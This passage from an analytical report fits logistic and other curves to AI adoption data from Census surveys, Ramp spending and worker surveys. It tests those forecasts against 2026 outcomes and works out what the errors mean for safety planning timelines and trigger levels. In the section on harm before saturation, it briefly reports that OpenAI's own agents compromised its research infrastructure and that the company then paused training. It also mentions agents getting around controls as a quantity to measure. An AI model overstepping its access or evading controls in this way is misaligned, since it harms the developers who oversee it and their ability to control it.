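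Older figures do not lie on this line. Goldschlag gives 4.6% for the start of 2024, and from there to September 2024 the log-odds rose at only about 0.3 a year. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two joined straight lines to the shares and found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. A logistic curve with b at 0.56 also gets steeper at this stage, but only from about 2.6 points a year before the break to about 4 after it. Poleg estimated the date of the break from the data and treats it as exploratory.

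### The current Census question

The new question, about AI in any business function, has a shorter record than the old one. Kent Applied lists 24 surveys from mid-November 2025 to early October 2026, when the Bureau changed the wording again. The Bureau sends each survey to a different sixth of its sample, so an average of six consecutive surveys covers every business in the sample once. These are the four averages, with the growth rate between each one and the next:

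| Surveys ending | Average share | Log-odds | b since the previous row | Date of 50% at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 16, 2025 to Jan 25, 2026 | 17.9% | −1.527 | | |
| Feb 8 to Apr 19, 2026 | 18.9% | −1.458 | 0.30 | Early 2031 |
| May 3 to Jul 12, 2026 | 20.8% | −1.340 | 0.51 | Early 2029 |
| Jul 26 to Oct 4, 2026 | 23.3% | −1.193 | 0.64 | Mid-2028 |

The growth rate doubled in about six months, which made the forecast date for reaching 50% adoption two and a half years earlier. Sampling error cannot easily explain the change. Each survey gets about 20,000 responses, so the margin of error on a six-survey average is a few tenths of a point, while the three increases were 1.0, 1.9 and 2.5 points.

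A least-squares line through the log-odds of all 24 surveys has a slope b of 0.50 per year, which gives a takeover time of 8.8 years and a midpoint in early 2029. The line summarizes the ten months reasonably well, but the model assumes a constant b, and b changed during this period.

Small firms may explain part of the acceleration. From December 2025 to May 2026, the Census Bureau found significant growth in AI use only among firms with 20 or more employees. In May, less than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees used AI. By early October, their six-survey average adoption rate was 23.3%, according to Willison. They make up about 57% of American firms, so overall adoption could not grow quickly until theirs did.

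### Lower ceilings

Nothing in the Census series gives a ceiling. On any logistic curve, the proportional growth rate falls as the share rises, and here it went from about 24% a year to 50%. A program that was free to choose the ceiling would therefore find no finite one. The forecaster has to pick some ceilings and see how much they matter. These are the results for three of them, each fitted to all 24 surveys:

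| Ceiling | b | Midpoint | Share at end of 2028 | Share at end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | Early 2029 | 49% | 72% |
| 60% | 0.60 | Mid-2027 | 43% | 54% |
| 30% | 1.28 | September 2025 | 30% | 30% |

The data count against the 30% ceiling. The midpoint of that curve falls before the first survey, so growth should have been slowing the whole time. Adoption is also well past 30% in some groups of firms, such as the information sector, where it was 40% in May. But the data can't distinguish a 60% ceiling from a 100% ceiling. The curves with those ceilings give 23.8% and 23.9% for October 4, when the survey found 24.6%.

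Ramp's index of business customers has reached a higher share, but it still leaves the ceiling uncertain. The index was 44.8% in October 2025, 50.4% in March 2026 and about 55.1% in August. The only logistic curve through these three points has a ceiling of 70%. With an August figure of 56%, the ceiling would be 101%. TechInformed reports 56% for July, so revisions or rounding alone could move the ceiling across this whole range.

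This table compares the fits to four series. The fits to the old Census question and to Ramp's index each use two points a year apart, and the fit to the survey of workers uses eight quarterly points from August 2024 to May 2026.

| Series | b | Takeover time | Date of 50%, ceiling 100% | End of 2028, ceiling 100% | End of 2028, ceiling 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms, old Census question | 0.56 | 7.8 years | Autumn 2029 | 41% | 35% |
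| Firms, new Census question | 0.50 | 8.8 years | Early 2029 | 49% | 43% |
| Workers using generative AI | 0.35 | 12.6 years | Around the end of 2026 | 67% | 56% |
| Ramp's customers | 0.48 | 9.1 years | March 2026 | 79% | 60% |

The growth rates are fairly similar, at 0.35 to 0.56, but the dates at which the series reach 50% are more than three years apart, mostly because the series start from different levels. The estimated date when half of businesses will use AI therefore depends about as much on the choice of measure as on the choice of ceiling.

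### Testing the forecasts on 2026

To test the models out of sample, a forecaster can fit them to each series up to an earlier date and compare the forecasts with what happened. The logistic forecasts below assume a ceiling of 100%. The straight-line forecasts use the same data, and the "no change" forecasts repeat the last figure. For Ramp, the two points are 6.6% in early 2023, from Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), and 44.8% in October 2025.

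| Series and last data used | Forecast for | Logistic | Straight line | No change | Firms' own expectation | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Census question, January 25, 2026 | July 26, 2026 | 23.2% | 22.7% | 18.9% | 22% | 21.8% |
| New Census question, May 3, 2026 | October 4, 2026 | 22.4% | 22.1% | 19.5% | At most 23% | 24.6% |
| Workers, November 2025 | May 2026 | 42.7% | 42.6% | 40.7% | None | 45.2% |
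| Ramp, October 2025 | October 2026 | 66% | 59% | 44.8% | None | 56.8% |

The logistic curve and the straight line gave nearly the same forecasts in the three short tests, and both beat the assumption of no change. The two have almost the same shape over a few months, so these tests provide very little evidence about whether adoption follows an S-curve. In the year-long test on Ramp's data, the straight line was off by about 2 points and the logistic curve by almost 10. The steep early growth after ChatGPT's launch raised the logistic curve's fitted growth rate, much as Marchetti and Nakicenovic warned could happen with new energy sources.

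The errors go in both directions. The fit to data through January was too high because the last point, 18.9%, happened to be high. The fit to data through May was too low because growth then sped up. In the workers' series, the forecast depends heavily on the drop in November 2024. Starting the fit there instead of in August 2024 raises the logistic forecast for May 2026 from 42.7% to 45.4%, which is almost exactly right, but there was no good reason to choose that starting point beforehand.

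Firms' own expectations were the best forecast for July. The 22% that Bonney and colleagues reported was within half a percentage point of the outcome. But even the highest expectation the Bureau had found by early May, 23%, was too low for October.

*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares firms' expectations of AI use with their later use from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and recently close to what they expected. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. It also reports that in late 2025, more than a fifth of businesses planned to use AI within six months, and slightly over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. The surveys that ended in that quarter average about 20.5%, which is also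 close to the planned share.

The summary of the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports an average error of under 2 percentage points, with large differences between industries. Assuming no change would have done about as well for most of the period, because use under the old question grew by at most about 2 points in six months. Firms' expectations have been clearly more useful since late 2025, and firms can base them on contracts and projects that do not yet appear in any adoption figure. But they reach only six months ahead and contain no information about a ceiling on adoption.

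Recent claims that AI adoption has reached its ceiling have been premature. In November 2025, Apollo's *AI adoption rates starting to flatten out across all firm sizes* drew this conclusion from both the Census and the Ramp data, and Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* followed in December. Adoption in Ramp's data then rose by about ten percentage points by July. It has been nearly flat again since, at 56.8% in October, but given the earlier false alarm, three flat months are weak evidence of a ceiling.

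### Published fits

Most published logistic curves for AI adoption have assumed parameters. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) uses both assumed parameters and parameters estimated from data. It forecasts how far AI agents will take over the work of 236 occupations in five American metropolitan areas, with an adoption curve for each area. The table shows which numbers came from data.

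| Curve | b | Midpoint | Ceiling | Where the numbers came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey's survey of companies, 2017–2025 | 0.25 | | | Fitted to 9 yearly points, R² = 0.70 |
| AI's share of US job postings on Indeed, 2019–2026 | 0.13 | 2030 | | Fitted to 373 weekly points, R² = 0.39 |
| Business software with built-in AI agents | 2.1 | | | Calculated from a forecast by the research firm Gartner |
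| AI agents, San Francisco Bay Area | 0.85 | Spring 2024 | 92% | Assumed |
| AI agents, Seattle, Austin and Boston | 0.62 | Start of 2025 | 85% | Assumed |
| AI agents, New York | 0.48 | Autumn 2025 | 78% | Assumed |

R² is the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. The values of 0.70 and 0.39 are very low for an S-curve fit. The logistic curve fitted to internet host counts had an R² of 0.998 and still forecast badly. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that adoption in McKinsey's survey did not follow a clean S-curve, and that job postings measure demand for AI workers more than use of AI.

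The 2030 midpoint in the Indeed fit is the year AI's share of job postings reaches half of its ceiling, which is around 13% of postings, not 100%. That ceiling follows from b at 0.13, which puts the curve at about 38% of its ceiling by early 2026, when AI's actual share was 4.8%. The fit also grows much more slowly than the recent data. The share rose from 2.7% in March 2025 to 4.8% in February 2026, a growth rate of about 0.65 a year if the ceiling is 100%, compared with 0.13 in the fit.

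Gartner forecast that AI agents would be in 40% of business applications by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. Gupta and Kumar got 2.1 by taking the natural logarithm of this eightfold increase, which treats the growth as exponential. On the log-odds scale, the same increase gives 2.5. More importantly, Gartner was forecasting how many applications will include agents, and customers may never use them.

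Gupta and Kumar then chose b = 0.85 for San Francisco because it lies between 0.25 and 2.1, a range so wide that it would justify almost any value. Their evidence for the midpoint is also weak. McKinsey found in mid-2025 that 62% of companies were at least experimenting with agents, and they place that level one to two years after the midpoint. That gap is right if b is between 0.25 and 0.5, but their own value of 0.85 gives only seven months. Their curve puts Bay Area adoption of agents at about 62% by early 2025, but a few months later only 23% of McKinsey's respondents were scaling agents up.

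Gupta and Kumar tested how much the assumed growth rate, b, matters. The share of Bay Area occupations that cross their threshold for moderate risk by 2027 is 2.5% if b is 0.40, 71% if it is 0.85 and 87% if it is 1.20. This range does not cover the gap between their assumption and the job-posting data, as they say it does, because even the slowest case is three times as fast as the Indeed fit and faster than the McKinsey one. The cities stay in the same order in every case, but this is mostly because their curves are assumed to have different midpoints and ceilings.

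*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) instead fits the Gompertz curve to the adoption of several technologies. In these fits, language models have the highest growth rate. They may well be spreading fastest, but the paper compares their first few years with much longer records of the other technologies, and early growth usually overstates the later pace.

### Vendors

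Ramp's data on AI companies are hard to fit with the multi-technology model, although the model seems a natural choice for competition between them. Ramp publishes the share of its customers that pay each company. As FRED Blog points out, these shares do not add up to the share that pay for any AI, because a business can pay several vendors. Kharazian gives 44.8% for Anthropic, 40.6% for OpenAI and 6.3% for SpaceXAI in October 2026. These add up to 91.7%, although only 56.8% of the businesses paid for any AI.

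The overlap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers has grown quickly. Their shares add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of all businesses, or half of those that paid for any AI, must have paid both. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* reported 14.3% for Anthropic, 35.8% for OpenAI and 44.8% overall for October 2025, so the overlap could then have been as small as 5.3%. Anthropic's share tripled in a year while OpenAI's also rose. Many businesses added a vendor without dropping the one they had, which a substitution model cannot represent.

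A forecaster might try to get around the problem by looking only at the ratio between the two leaders, which changes at a steady exponential rate in Peterka's version of the model. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic's adoption reached 34.4% in April and OpenAI's fell to 32.3%. The logarithm of the ratio of Anthropic's adoption to OpenAI's had risen by 0.98 in the previous six months. If that had continued, Anthropic would have had 74% of the pair's combined total by October. Instead, the ratio hardly moved and Anthropic had 52%, because OpenAI's adoption recovered by more than eight points.

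SpaceXAI shows how a logistic forecast for a small competitor can go wrong. The share of Ramp's businesses paying SpaceXAI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October, which adds 0.45 to the log-odds. If the log-odds kept rising at that rate, half of Ramp's businesses would be paying it by April 2027. Kharazian thinks SpaceXAI could follow Anthropic's path, but because of its coding product and computing capacity. Marchetti and Nakicenovic would have told the forecaster to discard one month of growth at such a small share.

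Shares of spending or of tokens would add up to 100% and so meet the model's main condition, but they would differ greatly from shares based on the number of paying businesses. On Ramp's dashboard, the average price of a million tokens is $0.46 at OpenAI, $0.61 at Anthropic and $0.56 for the two together. If the combined price is an average over all their tokens, OpenAI sold about a third of those tokens and received about 27% of the money, although the two companies have almost the same number of paying businesses.

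Even the direction of the change depends on the measure. In October, Anthropic's share of businesses rose by 1.1 points and OpenAI's stayed flat, but spending on tokens grew faster at OpenAI. A forecast based on business share would have Anthropic pulling ahead, while one based on token spending would have OpenAI catching up. Falling prices also affect spending. On the dashboard, OpenAI's average price fell by 42% between two readings and Anthropic's by 16%, so a vendor can sell more tokens and still lose revenue. Several years of monthly spending data might average out this noise, but the detailed series are only months or a few years old, and people no longer buy the models that were on sale when they began.

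### A product that changes as it spreads

The two-technology model assumes that the product doesn't change, which was closer to true of hybrid corn than it is of AI. A company that bought a few chatbot subscriptions in 2024 and started using coding agents in 2026 made two different decisions, but an adoption rate counts it once. Norton and Bass's model of successive generations could treat chatbots and agents as separate products, but it would need the number of potential buyers that agents add, which no data series measures yet.

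In Peterka's model, the growth rate b depends on the gap between the costs of the old and new technologies. If the new technology keeps getting cheaper relative to the old one, b rises during the substitution, which could explain the acceleration in the Census data. Token prices have fallen fast, but most of the firms that adopted AI in 2026 probably bought subscriptions, whose prices fall much less, so better products and familiarity may have mattered more. The adoption figures alone can't separate these causes.

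Spending has changed pace even more than adoption. Ramp (2026) found that businesses' monthly AI spending quadrupled between February 2025 and February 2026. In October it grew by 1.65%, or about 22% annualized. An S-curve fitted to spending would put the midpoint between these two periods. That could be right, or new uses could speed up spending growth again. Customer support went from almost nothing to a noticeable part of the total in four months, but Kharazian doubts that it can replace the growth that came from coding.

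New uses also raise the ceiling, and some researchers have tried to include this in their models. Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, models AI adoption inside a firm as three successive waves, each with its own logistic curve, and lets the ceiling rise as AI capabilities improve. This describes the problem well, but Barr set the growth rates by judgment. The third wave's rate is 30% lower than the second's because a 2024 evaluation found that AI agents could do little on their own, and agents have improved a lot since then. Barr's scores correlated with the later profit margins of ten companies, but that does not test the adoption curves.

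Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, make the ceiling depend on other technologies. In their model, a technology's level y and its ceiling u follow

dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/u)

du/dt = σ·max(0, S − y)

where S is the sum of the levels of related technologies, r is the growth rate and σ is the rate at which progress spreads between them. They simulate ten technologies, each related to five others. If all ten are at the same level, S is 5y and the ceiling rises at 4σy. The system then settles into exponential growth at a rate of 4σr/(r + 4σ), and the technology never saturates. With r at 0.5 and σ at 0.1, for example, growth continues at 22% a year and the level stays at 56% of the ceiling. Someone who measured the ceiling at any moment would conclude that the technology was just past its midpoint, and would be wrong every time.

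Roman and Bertolotti then add supply, demand and investment. When investment is too high, or progress spreads too fast, the model produces chaotic booms and busts, and they warn that the same could happen to AI. They reproduced the boom and bust in 6.1 million sales of non-fungible tokens (digital certificates of ownership) from 2017 to 2021. They did not fit the model to AI adoption, and they gave every technology the same r and σ for simplicity. The model is useful because it allows adoption to fall, which logistic and Bass curves do not, but it does not predict when a bust in AI would happen or how large it would be.

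## What the errors do to timelines used in safety planning

Planners use AI timelines to decide when to start preparing, so a forecast error matters only if it changes what they do. A two-year error in the date when half of firms use AI is harmless to a department that can write its rules in six months, but serious for one that must first recruit and train inspectors. Some of the most urgent plans do not depend on how many firms use AI.

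### Which plans depend on adoption

| What has to be ready | What the timing depends on | Does a forecast of firm adoption help? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI in hiring, lending or customer service | Adoption rate among firms | Yes |
| Monitoring of incidents at ordinary firms | Adoption rate among firms | Yes |
| Liability insurance | Adoption rate and intensity of use | Partly |
| Support for displaced workers | Share of work hours that AI takes over | Partly |
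| Defenses against AI-assisted attacks | Capability of the models that attackers can get | No |
| Safeguards on AI systems that do AI research | Use inside a few companies | No |

The share of firms that use AI is only a rough guide to the claims insurers will face, because one heavy user could cause more claims than hundreds of firms that draft emails with a chatbot. It is also only a rough guide to when workers will need support, because workers estimated AI's share of the work at a little over 2% in mid-2026, when more than a fifth of firms used it.

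AI use inside a few companies can change much faster than any national figure, and a survey of firms counts each company as one adopter however much its use grows. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Over 21 working days, that is about $12,600, roughly 770 times what the median business in Ramp's data spends on AI per employee in a month. Before June, OpenAI's research agents worked fewer hours than its researchers did, but by mid-August they did 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

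Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents have at least doubled what a researcher gets done. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it. But even a much smaller gain would not show up in the Census data.

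### From forecast errors to planning errors

A ceiling that is too low makes preparation look less urgent. A ceiling of 60% fits the Census data about as well as one of 100%, but it moves the date when half of firms use AI from early 2029 to early 2030. With a ceiling of 30%, adoption never reaches half of firms, and a planner would see no reason to prepare for it. The premature claims in late 2025 that adoption had flattened could have had the same effect on a department setting its 2026 budget.

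A fitted midpoint that is too early usually harms planning in the same way, because the fitted ceiling is then too low. A safety team that believed the logistic fit to METR's time horizons would have planned for a ceiling that AIs had already passed.

If the forecaster fixes the ceiling at 100%, though, a midpoint that is too early would hurry planners. For example, the logistic forecast for electric cars put the midpoint in 2024 instead of around 2030. To interpret a forecast midpoint, planners therefore need to know whether the forecaster fitted the ceiling or assumed it.

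A growth rate estimated from a subsidized start also makes adoption look too fast, as it probably did in the logistic fit to Ramp's early data. Free chatbots and trial subscriptions probably speed up early AI adoption as launch capital did for new energy sources. Planners who rely on such a rate build capacity too soon, so inspectors have few cases and rules are written around the first products on the market.

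A break in the data can look like a surge in adoption. Suppose a forecaster joins the results from the Census Bureau's old question to those from its new one, and draws a log-odds line from 3.7% in September 2023 to 17.3% in November 2025. The line has a growth rate of 0.78 a year and projects that half of firms will use AI by late 2027. Without the jump caused by the new wording, the rate is 0.49 and the date is early 2029. A government could rush through emergency measures because of the earlier date. After learning of the mistake, it might also distrust the data and dismiss the real acceleration of 2026.

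### A regulator that needs four years

Suppose a regulator needs four years to hire staff, write rules and set up inspections, and wants to finish before half of American firms use AI. The table applies this lead time to the curves fitted to the Census data. The last column shows how long the regulator would be unprepared if it started in January 2027 and finished in January 2031.

| Fit | Half of firms use AI | Latest start | Time unprepared |
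|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new questions joined by mistake | Late 2027 | Late 2023 | 3 years |
| New question, growth rate of summer 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2024 | 2½ years |
| New question, all surveys, ceiling 100% | Early 2029 | Early 2025 | 2 years |
| Old question, ceiling 100% | Autumn 2029 | Autumn 2025 | Just over 1 year |
| New question, all surveys, ceiling 60% | Early 2030 | Early 2026 | 10 months |
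| New question, growth rate of early 2026 | Early 2031 | Early 2027 | None |
| New question, all surveys, ceiling 30% | Never | No need to start | None |

A careful forecaster would reject the joined series and the 30% ceiling. The other five dates are still spread over two and a half years, but the regulator needed to start before now to meet four of them and needs to start now to meet the fifth. It can therefore decide to begin without knowing which fit is right. The choice of fit matters more for deciding how to cover the gap, for example by introducing the quickest measures first or borrowing staff from other agencies.

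In April 2026, the regulator could easily have wrongly concluded that it had about nine months before work had to start, because the growth rate between the two latest sets of surveys gave a forecast date of early 2031. By October, the growth rate had doubled and the forecast date had moved to mid-2028, so the regulator was already more than two years late in starting.

The choice of measure can matter even more. If the regulator's job were to protect workers who use AI, it might aim to be ready when half of workers use generative AI in their jobs. The fit to the workers' survey puts that at around the end of 2026. The regulator would have had to start preparing in late 2022, about when ChatGPT came out and nearly two years before the survey began.

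### Does diffusion set the pace?

In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on capabilities, which they expect to keep improving quickly. If they are right, adoption curves are the right kind of forecast for most planning, and governments have at least some time to act.

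The Census finding that most adopters have changed nothing about their business supports this view, as do Ramp's data on when businesses use AI. If agents worked around the clock without people, businesses would use about a seventh (14%) of their tokens on Sundays. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of ordinary card transactions. This is probably because employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

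The finding is good evidence about the typical business but weaker evidence about autonomous use. Although Sunday's share of token use fell, businesses used more tokens on Sundays than before if weekly use rose by more than 56% over those three quarters, and spending had been growing much faster than that in the year to February 2026. The Sunday figure also leaves out agents that run overnight from Monday to Friday. And Ramp's customers are not where forecasters expect AI to automate research first.

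Data from inside the labs bear more directly on that question. Naam estimated from benchmarks that the best AI on September 1 should have had a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Part of the gap arises because neither company was using the best AI, but a large gap remained when Naam compared the same models. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. His explanation is that benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier.

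These figures look worse than others from the same company because they require an 80% success rate, which is a demanding standard. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They also failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. The two sets of figures are compatible, since an agent can succeed on about half of its long tasks and still fail one short task in five. The lower success standard may be the right one for planners to use if people check every result, and the higher one if nobody does.

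Naam had little data from Anthropic, which had published much less than OpenAI. Anthropic also has the strongest evidence of any company for the other side of the argument.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to speed up AI research well before most firms have reorganized around it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this as an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up. They also put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

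Their main evidence was METR's study of Anthropic, which found that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

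The evidence for the doubling has serious limits. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Naam objects to benchmarks in general for this reason. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot check the most important step.

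Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, which gave dates for a superhuman AI researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because most of them rely on METR's study or on Anthropic's own figures. An error in either would move several of the dates in the same direction.

Forecasts of capability have missed in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. They later raised the figure to about 75%. Their model of August 2026 then predicted progress that was too slow, if METR's estimate is right. Such models can also depend heavily on one number that nobody can measure well. METR's *A simpler AI timelines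 model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one parameter of the AI Futures Project's earlier model, which sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Early data do not settle the value of that parameter, just as they do not settle the ceiling of a logistic curve.

Forecasts can also go out of date within weeks, as Cotra's January forecast of time horizons did. She had given a 20% chance that the best horizon would exceed about 40 hours by the end of the year, but by March 5 she expected more than 100 hours. No AI had yet passed her median forecast, but Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once, and ten months remained. She also argued that long horizons may matter less than they seem to, because a month-long project can be divided among several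 workers. A team of AIs that reliably did 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects, though she thought this would probably not work fully because someone has to keep the whole project in mind.

The two sides disagree less about firm adoption than it first seems. An AI system doing research at three or four companies would hardly change the Census figure, so slow adoption is weak evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecast. Fast progress inside a lab is equally weak evidence that half of firms will adopt AI sooner. The two sides mainly disagree about whether success on well-defined research tasks will carry over to open-ended work, and whether slow organizational change would still delay the use of very capable AI. OpenAI's data support some caution about the carryover to open-ended work. More than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least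 one human intervention, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

There is a strong case that the speed of AI adoption determines the timeline for rules, insurance and worker support. The case is weak for risks that begin inside the labs, which an adoption forecast alone does not predict.

### Harm before saturation

Attackers don't need their victims to use AI. CyberScoop reported that on November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a clear increase since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. In Japan, according to Nippon.com, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The October rate is about eight times the spring rate, although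 only some of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

AI adoption among American firms rose by less than half a percentage point between early October and early November. The figures are from different countries, but no country's adoption rate grows eightfold in half a year once it has reached a quarter of firms. The number of attacks depends on how capable and cheap the models are and on how many people want to misuse them. A few thousand attackers would be too few to show up in a survey of firms.

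The British agency also said that the attacks used familiar methods and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Firms could have prepared for the attacks without forecasting AI adoption.

Some harm can begin inside a single company. On July 20, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, which an adoption forecast would not have predicted. It temporarily shut down the service on which it trained its models, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its newest models intended for release.

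### A planning procedure

The planner should start with the harm and work back to the quantity it depends on. For biased hiring software, that is the number of firms that use AI to hire, which is much smaller than the number that use AI at all. For attacks, it is what the cheapest available models can do. For automated research, useful measures include how researchers divide their time, how often agents work without human intervention, and how often agents get around controls. If no one publishes the quantity, paying for a survey or requiring companies to report it may be more useful than improving the curve.

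Next, the planner should fit the data with several ceilings and keep every one that the data allow. For the Census series, these include 60% and 100%. The plan should work under all of them, or include a step that changes if one turns out to be wrong. Ceilings work poorly for capability because nobody knows the limit. There the planner can compare a continued exponential, a faster one and a plateau, and ask what would have to be ready in each case.

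The planner then has to compare the cost of being early with the cost of being late. Let T be the uncertain date when the need arises, and suppose that each year of being ready too early costs c_e and each year of being late costs c_l. The expected cost is lowest when the planner aims to be ready at the date R for which

P(T < R) = c_e / (c_e + c_l)

If being ready a year late does as much harm as being ready a year early, the planner should aim for the median forecast date. If a year late is four times as bad, the planner should aim for a date with only a 20% chance that the need will arise first. Planning around the median therefore treats the two errors as equally bad, perhaps unintentionally. Being early can be worse for some measures. A rule that takes effect too early may fit the wrong product and be hard to change, whereas trained staff remain useful whatever firms end up buying.

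A trigger level is safer than a date, because the planner can observe a share today but can only forecast a date. If the need arises at a share F, preparation takes ℓ years and the log-odds rise by b a year, work should start at the share f* for which

ln(f*/(1 − f*)) = ln(F/(1 − F)) − bℓ

These are the trigger levels for being ready when half of firms use AI, with a ceiling of 100% and the range of growth rates in the Census data during 2026:

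| Time needed to prepare | b = 0.30 | b = 0.50 | b = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 43% | 38% | 35% |
| 2 years | 35% | 27% | 22% |
| 4 years | 23% | 12% | 7% |

With adoption at 25%, the trigger for preparations that take four years has passed at every growth rate, but the trigger for those that take two years has passed only at the fastest. Measures that take a year can wait a little. The triggers for long preparations are very low, at shares such as 7% or 12%, where the data constrain the ceiling least. A planner who waits for certainty about the ceiling will therefore miss any trigger for a four-year project.

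Interested parties may also disagree about whether a trigger has been reached, and someone has to decide. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which requires that progress be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly be the cause. In a filing in early November, the company said it might meet the threshold soon. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A trigger should therefore name the measurement, the baseline and an outside body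 that will apply it, and should be low enough to leave time for disputes.

A timeline used in safety planning should cover an activity rather than a single product. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. The following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the affected training work fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the lost computing power, so the total hardly changed.

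Finally, the planner should refit on a schedule fixed in advance. Refitting every three months suits the Census data, because six consecutive surveys cover the whole sample once. Refitting once a year is too slow for AI. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months, and Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* criticizes yearly reporting for the same reason. The planner should also refit whenever a survey changes its wording.

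Planners should keep old forecasts next to new ones, so they can easily notice a midpoint that moves later with every refit. They should also record what people did in response to each forecast. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a forecast can turn out too gloomy because people acted on it, and they count that as a success.
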